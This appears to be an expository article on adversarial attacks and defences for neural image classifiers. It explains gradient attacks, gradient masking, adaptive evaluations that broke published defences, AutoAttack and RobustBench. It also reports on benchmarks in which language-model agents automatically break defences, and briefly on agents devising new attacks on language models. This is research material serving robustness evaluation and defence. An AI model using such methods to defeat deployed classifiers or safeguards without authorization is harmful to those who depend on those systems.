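# Adversarial Robustness of Neural Classifiers: Measured Progress and the Level Needed in Practice

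## What does robust accuracy measure?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a vector of pixel values and the labels are words such as "cat" or "truck". A neural classifier passes the vector through many layers of simple arithmetic to compute a score for each label, then returns the label with the highest score. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which a program adjusts in small steps during training to lower a loss, a quantity that grows when the correct label gets a poor score. Clean accuracy is the share of test images, none of them used in training, that the finished network labels correctly.

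An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst alteration those limits allow. A classifier that is highly accurate on unaltered inputs can have no robust accuracy. In a table from about 2020 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, a network trained in the ordinary way labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.00% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

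### How researchers found the weakness

Spammers were misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones well before anyone attacked an image network, and security researchers had already studied such evasion for simple, mostly linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 but went online later, extended these attacks to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. The attacker uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the "malicious" score fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats until the total change reaches a set maximum.

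One experiment tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted keywords in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always evaded a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

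The neural networks in the same experiment appeared much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the networks' score function, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search continued past these regions and more files evaded detection. Much of the apparent robustness had come from a weak search, and researchers have had to guard against this mistake ever since.

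Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial example that a person could hardly tell from the original. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51% even though it made the digits hardly readable. The crafted images also fooled classifiers they were not built for, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of classifiers.

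### What a threat model states

A robustness figure needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker is allowed to change, what they know, and what they want. No classifier can withstand an attacker with no limits, who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

An attacker's knowledge of the network can range from complete to slight. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, also separates attacks by goal: error-generic attacks aim for any wrong label, and error-specific attacks aim for a particular one. The standard benchmarks assume full knowledge and count any error as a success for the attacker, and both assumptions are the least favourable ones for the defender.

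For the allowed change, researchers mostly use a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. Write δ for the list of changes to all the pixel values. The two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first, l-infinity, measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so every value may change by up to ε at once. The second, l2, is ordinary straight-line distance, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same limit.

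Most published figures come from three sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, set the budgets that nearly everyone now uses: 8/255 in l-infinity for both CIFAR sets, 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. The l-infinity budgets are fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

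These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, because if an attack really turns a horse into a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" is correct. The assumption holds for most images, though *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human trial that about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label.

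With a threat model in place, robust accuracy has an exact definition. For a classifier f and budget ε,

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The term in curly brackets is 1 if the classifier gives the altered image x + δ its correct label y, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over every change within the budget, so an image scores 0 if any one of them causes an error. The expectation averages these scores over images, in practice over the test set. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

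### A case where the answer is exact

Take a linear classifier that separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-sized images. It has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a cat picture and a budget of 8/255 lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, always by the full 8/255. Every one of these moves pushes the total down by the same tiny amount, and together they come to

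$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The cat image's score has dropped from a fairly safe 0.90 to −0.06, so the classifier now labels it a dog. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each move by coin flip, the moves would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have shifted by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker in robustness tests.

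Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this argument forward as the main cause of the whole phenomenon. The shift equals the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even though no single pixel moves any further. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A linear model has none, and theirs was helpless: a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error at a budget of 0.25. (That budget would be enormous for a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible.)

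The same toy classifier shows why figures under different norms cannot be compared. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, moves each by only about 2.3 levels out of 255 and can shift the total by at most 0.28.

Computing a linear classifier's robust accuracy therefore requires no search for attacks. Leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further, an image stays correctly classified under every perturbation within the l-infinity budget exactly when its total has the right sign and an absolute value above 0.96. The robust accuracy is the fraction of images that meet this condition.

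### Why measured figures are bounds

Deep networks have no such shortcut. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly under a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice the time needed can grow extremely fast with network size. Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from above and below.

From above, they attack. When an attack finds a change that fools the network, that image is definitely not robust. When it finds none, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that exists. Accuracy under attack can therefore overstate robust accuracy and can never understate it. From below, they prove. Certification methods establish for some images that no allowed change alters the correct label, and the share of such images is the certified accuracy. These methods err the other way, since they can fail to certify an image that is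 in fact safe. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the resulting order as

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose that for one network and one perturbation budget, a proof certifies 3,000 of 10,000 test images as robust, while the best attack leaves 6,000 correctly classified. The network's true robust accuracy is somewhere between 30% and 60%. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a better proof would raise the lower bound, without any change to the network.

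### Two attacks, step by step

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the linear example carried over to networks. Goodfellow and colleagues run the network on an image x, compute the loss L for the correct label y, and then use backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how the loss depends on the weights θ, to find how it depends on each pixel value instead. They throw away the size of each of these slopes and keep the sign. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

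$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear in the pixels within the budget, no allowed change could increase it more than FGSM's. FGSM takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and it fooled an undefended digit network on 89.4% of images at the same budget of 0.25.

A network's loss usually bends, however, and the slope at the starting point says less and less about the landscape further out. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and looking at the slope afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It goes as follows:

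1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For l-infinity this just means trimming any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

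In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Eight such steps can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the attack has enough steps to reverse an earlier change to a pixel.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. One of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The last three figures are all upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, and reporting only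 the FGSM figure would have overstated it by more than ten points. The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is also a rough sign that this network is not close to linear within the budget, though the same may not be true of undefended networks.

RobustBench later listed the model from that paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this kind of network, but it is not guaranteed to hold in general. A more recent copy of the RobustBench tables includes an entry that scores 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under a stronger attack designed for that model. Its AutoAttack score would put it first in its table by two points, but the lower score puts it just behind another entry at 42.66%.

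### Training against the attack

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss small on clean images. Mądry and colleagues ask for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by maximizing the loss, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing weights that minimize that maximum. In practice, a program runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It has to generate new adversarial examples at every step because the weights have changed since the previous ones were made. For the linear classifier above, the inner problem has a closed-form solution. The worst attack always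 reduces the margin by 0.96, so the defender trains as if every image's margin were 0.96 smaller.

Danskin's theorem justifies adjusting weights at the worst point found, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily in their runs.

The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with FGSM and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size barely helped. But they tested the network with the same attack they had used in training. In later experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on FGSM at large perturbation budgets fit only that narrow kind of example and showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against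 PGD sometimes returned the same label for every input.

Adversarial training requires more computation and lowers clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained normally and 87.3% when trained adversarially. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models have narrowed this gap but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

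### What the number leaves out

Robust accuracy counts two kinds of error together: images that the network misclassifies without an attack, and images that it misclassifies only when attacked. The network above gets 54.2% of images wrong under 20-step PGD. Of those 54.2 percentage points, 12.7 are images it already got wrong, and the attack causes the other 41.5. The attack therefore succeeds on a little under half of the images that the network would otherwise get right.

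Robust accuracy is also an average over classes that can differ widely. Croce and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy mostly follows its clean accuracy, but that deer in CIFAR-10 are an exception, with a significant drop under l-infinity attacks. The average is therefore a poor guide for a user who needs to classify deer. Scores also have sampling error because the test set is finite. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about half a point on 10,000 images and about 0.7 points on the 5,000 ImageNet images that the leaderboard uses. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that because the models share the same test images, but a lead of a tenth of a point is still weak evidence that one model is more robust.

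Robust accuracy is measured for one perturbation budget, one norm and one level of attacker knowledge. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step attack with full access to it, but 64.2% when the same attack had to craft its images on an independently trained copy. Real attackers may also be less constrained than the test assumes, because they need not respect a norm budget. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

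A robust accuracy of 70% means that on 70% of the test images, no change within the attack budget fools the network. On the other 30%, a successful change exists, and an attacker with full access and a good enough search will find it and can reuse it indefinitely. The figure is easily misread as a 30% chance of success for each attempt, but for a fixed network and a fixed image, either some allowed change works or none does. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on who chooses the image. The benchmark assigns the attacker each test image, whereas an attacker with many photographs of the same object needs only one of them to be vulnerable.

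## How is a claimed defence tested?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a defence may score highly just because the attack was weak. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers attacked dozens of published defences again, more carefully, and found that many of the original attacks had missed adversarial examples.

In early papers, researchers usually proposed a defence, ran a few existing attacks on it and reported the accuracy that remained. But a defence changes the problem the attacker has to solve, so an attack designed for an ordinary network may not work on a defended one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while supporting the claim means showing that no attack can work. Researchers now expect a defence to be tested against an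 adaptive attack, which is designed specifically for that defence by someone who knows how it works.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

By 2017 nobody had a reliable way to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, and many researchers had turned to detecting such images and refusing to label them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers. The weakest has the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. The second knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a substitute for it. The strongest has both the classifier and the detector's weights.

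One detector was a second network that took the activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that didn't take the detector into account. The best detector they could train caught 81% of those examples and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images. An attacker who knew about the detector evaded it completely. This required changes to the images that were 34% larger on average than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

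To evade a detector, the attacker treats it as part of the classifier. For a classifier of handwritten digits, "adversarial" becomes an eleventh label, and the attacker searches in the usual way for a small change that produces a wrong digit. This worked every time against a detector that had caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it, and the changes were only about 10% larger than that attacker's.

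Another detector relied on a quirk of its dataset. Its designers had noticed that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where pixels are nearly always exactly zero because the dataset's creators centred each digit in a frame. Attacks tend to change these pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

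Even an attacker who knew about a defence could fail to attack it well. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 by an attacker unaware of it, and 60% when Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to it. That result alone would have made the defence look fairly useful. But the detector computed its uncertainty from probabilities, which vary over many orders of magnitude, so the attack's search could not balance this uncertainty against the size of the change to the image. Carlini and Wagner then chose a different objective for the search and evaded the detector.

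In the tests, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks use the gradient to find small changes that raise the loss. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless for this purpose, but changes within the budget still cause errors. The masked gradient can be zero, random or wrong. Masking happened by accident when flat regions stalled the attack by Biggio and colleagues on PDF detectors.

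Athalye and colleagues looked for gradient masking in nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. All nine were said to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a formal proof. They found that seven depended on gradient masking.

Thermometer encoding shows the mechanism most clearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Moving a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 therefore doesn't change the network's input, and the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. But 0.71 becomes 1111111000, and a budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is enough to push a pixel from 0.69 over the threshold. The attacker can still change the network's input, but no longer has a useful gradient for choosing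 which pixels to change.

Ordinary gradient steps do not work on this defence, so its designers devised an attack for the encoded inputs, trained the network adversarially against that attack, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial training without the encoding gave around 50%.

Their own results showed that the white-box attack was missing errors. It left accuracy at 80%, but accuracy fell to 67% when they used adversarial examples made on a different network with ordinary adversarial training. An attacker with full access can also copy images from another network, so a white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as far as an attack without access.

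Athalye and colleagues approximated the slope. They ran the image forward through the real encoding but replaced each abrupt step with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at every point, but following it over many iterations still leads to an adversarial example. With the encoding and adversarial training combined, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained only against a weaker attack. With the encoding alone, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%.

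Other defences in the group masked the gradient with randomness. If a defence resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws to find a change that works on most of them. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong in all ten trials.

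The third kind of masking comes from very long computations. PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each input towards a more probable image before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the generator's many operations. Because the new image is close to the original, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the generator returned its input unchanged. The accuracies below, from Athalye and colleagues, cover the defences with a clear figure before and after.

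| Defence | Dataset | Source of the masking | Reported accuracy | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | abrupt steps | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | abrupt steps | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | abrupt steps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
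| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | long computation | 46% | 9% |

The attack on another defence, for handwritten digits, only partly succeeded and left 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level. They measured 47% accuracy for one of the two, the method of Mądry and colleagues.

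### Signs that an attack is failing

The comparison that exposed thermometer encoding is one of several that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Each has a result that a working attack must produce, so any other result means the attack is at fault. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attack should succeed more often as its budget grows. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy must fall to zero, and if it stops at 10%, the search is faulty. Trying 100,000 random points around an image should not find errors that a gradient attack missed.

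Anyone can easily run these checks on published figures without access to the model. A failed check proves that an attack is too weak, but Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence that passes all of them may still have masked gradients.

### Thirteen more defences

Two years later, Carlini and a different group of co-authors checked whether things had improved (Tramèr et al., 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and published results for all of them. They broke all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model, which means the defence had added nothing.

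The thirteen defences were hand-picked, so they cannot give a failure rate for the whole field. The result is still striking because adaptive attacks had become routine in the meantime. Almost no defence paper included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected the answer to his title to be "undeniably". Only three of the thirteen papers had made no attempt at an adaptive attack. The rest had tried and failed to find a strong one, usually because the defence made gradient descent difficult, a problem already known from earlier defences. Carlini was most worried that the papers argued at length that their defences did not have this problem.

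Several evaluations reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. Others used a loss that measured the attack's success poorly. Suppose an attack maximizes the sum of two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for passing a detector. The image with the highest total may fool the classifier extremely well but not pass the detector, in which case even a perfect search fails. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations relied on inconsistent losses.

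Their own attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques, usually just gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. In complicated defences, often only one or two components mattered, so the attack could concentrate on those. They also saw the thermometer result again. Several teams had combined their defence with adversarial training but trained against an attack that was too weak, and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives alone.

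Carlini thinks this persists more because of incentives than because of mathematics. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to spend another month breaking it, since the best outcome is a negative result that nobody will publish. Each big conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers at the time, and too few reviewers could tell a good evaluation from a bad one. He also thought reviewers expected too much. They tended to reject papers that claimed robustness only against a restricted attacker, which pushed authors towards broad claims they could not support.

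### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Defenders might not attack their own work well, so one response is a test that leaves them nothing to choose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack for this purpose, which runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings.

The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. In ordinary PGD the tester picks the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak network look strong. The automatic version starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. It checks progress at fixed points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the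 step size and restarts from the best point so far. This makes the search broad at first and more local later.

The second attack uses the same step rule with a different loss, because the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks as the network's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%. If a network scores "cat" 2 points higher than "dog", the probability of "dog" is about 12% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score in the network by 100 leaves the label for every image unchanged but widens the gap to 200 points. The probability of "dog" is then around 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD makes no progress. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

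Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, divides one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label, so its sign shows whether the attack succeeded. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

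Changing the loss seems to matter more than automating the step size. Croce and Hein compared the two changes on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The best fixed setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic step sizes lowered that to 54.00%, and also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that turns the correct label into a wrong one, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The first two attacks instead stay within the budget and try to increase the loss. Because FAB does not try to increase the same loss, it can succeed on images where the first two get stuck.

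Square Attack, the fourth, is a black-box attack that submits up to 5,000 altered versions of an image and uses only the network's scores. It never computes a gradient, so gradient masking cannot disrupt it in the way it disrupts the other three. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that the others failed on, the gradients are probably masked.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. If two attacks each fool a network on a different 40 of 100 images, a paper that reports them separately can quote 60% robust accuracy for each, although the network withstands both attacks on only 20 images.

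Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases. The drop was more than ten points for 13 models but smaller for most, so most published figures were too high but still meaningful. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

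### What RobustBench admits and flags

A fixed test is reliable only for the kind of model it was designed for, and the RobustBench leaderboard therefore restricts what it accepts. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The network must have gradients that are not zero in general, which rules out thermometer encoding and its relatives.
- It must give the same output every time for the same input, which rules out random resizing.
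- It must not run an optimization loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These rules correspond quite closely to the three kinds of masking in the 2018 defences. They also exclude methods that might work, and Croce and colleagues conceded that this could bias the leaderboard. They argued that a reliable ranking of fewer defences is more useful than an unreliable ranking of all of them. They said they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

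The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself instead of accepting submitted figures. When AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly unreliable, the team also tries an adaptive attack and invites others to do the same. If any outside attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the team reports the lower figure in a separate column of the leaderboard.

Croce and colleagues describe the same warning sign, a black-box attack that outperforms white-box ones. They saw it with one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is no use. On this network, the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished, and AutoAttack's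 final figure was 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.40%. The standard test had correctly shown that the defence was weak, but it had overstated its robust accuracy by a factor of more than two.

### Purification by diffusion models

Researchers still propose the kinds of defences that RobustBench excludes. One approach that became popular in the 2020s uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The defender adds random noise to an incoming image, uses the model to remove it over many steps, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The defender hopes that this also removes the attacker's changes. The approach resembles PixelDefend, and it combines two of the old obstacles to measurement because the output is random and the gradient has to pass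 through a very long computation.

The first evaluations reported substantial robustness. According to Talluri's survey of evaluation methods, *AUTO-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this robustness collapses once the tester computes the gradient through the diffusion steps correctly and samples the randomness properly. Earlier tests had used flawed gradients and often purified each image only once. A second team independently reached the same conclusion with a system called DiffHammer.

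The number of random draws matters because an attacker can usually submit the same image again. If an altered image gets through on one draw in ten, the defence will probably pass a test with a single draw, but over 50 draws the chance that the image gets through at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A defender can respond by purifying the image many times and taking a majority vote, which removes the benefit of one lucky draw. Kassis and colleagues defeated the majority-vote versions too, so lucky single draws cannot fully explain their attack's success.

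Talluri's survey is a second-hand account by a single independent researcher, and it is imprecise in places. Talluri writes that AutoAttack revealed overestimates of more than ten points in most cases, but Croce and Hein counted 13 such cases out of more than 50. However, two teams agree on the main finding about purification, and it fits what happened to similar defences in 2018.

The survey also covers problems with models that RobustBench does accept. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some choices of batch size, learning rate and other settings. Another team designed an attack for networks in which one part of the loss has such a large gradient that the other parts have little effect on the total. The attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A deterministic network with ordinary gradients can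 therefore get a score that is too high, though these models do not seem to fail as completely as the defences of 2018.

### Can a program design adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. This was a reasonable conclusion in 2020. It meant that every defence AutoAttack could not reliably test needed an expert with time to spare, and there were few such experts.

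*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break a defence. The agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs code, then uses the result to try again. It receives the defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defended classifier gets wrong. A program can check the answer by running the classifier, so nobody has to judge whether an attack is clever or original.

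To collect real research code, the researchers began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model cut those to 1,652 that might describe defences. They then sorted these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code would not run even after a few hours of effort, typically because it depended on outdated software. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. For comparison, they added 24 exercises from a self-study course, in which known defences are rewritten to be as short and clear as possible.

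A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. A defence can therefore miss its original claim without counting as broken. For example, one that claimed 80% and fell to 45% might not count. A perfect attacker would not score 100%, because a few defences in the set may hold up. The network of Mądry and colleagues would narrowly survive, since AutoAttack leaves it at 44.04% and half of its 87.3% clean accuracy is 43.65%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their versions of some defences may be simplified or badly tuned, so a break in the benchmark does not prove that the defence in the original paper fails.

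In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations. The researchers divided the work into four stages. The agent ran 31 of the 51 defences in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and extended it to a many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. The agents also never found the right repair for masked gradients, where a gradient exists but does not help the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had said that this part of the job needs a person.

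The results improved within months. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37%, or about 19 of the 51. The ensemble reached 87% on the exercises. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises, at 75% against 79%, but broke only 13% of the real defences.

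The 2020 claim is therefore too strong, since programs can now break many defences without expert help. It is less clear how many of those breaks required much tailoring of the attack to the defence. In some cases the hard part was probably getting messy code to run, and a standard attack was then enough. Some of the defences also had published breaks that the models could have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

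These figures come from models that are more than a year old, and there does not seem to be a published score for a 2026 model. The project's page of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given how much language models have improved at programming since then, today's agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), a related study of attacks against language models, agents started from a library of existing attack methods and produced new ones that outperformed all of the more than 30 methods they were compared with.

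## How much has accuracy under attack improved?

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 correctly classifies 44% of test images under AutoAttack. The best network now listed on RobustBench correctly classifies about 74%. These figures can be compared because the RobustBench team ran the same attacks on old and new networks, with the same l-infinity budget of 8/255.

The table shows the main changes in method between them. Nearly all of these networks are WideResNets, a standard design for small images. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a basic version, so a WideResNet-70-16 is deeper and wider than a WideResNet-28-10.

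| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
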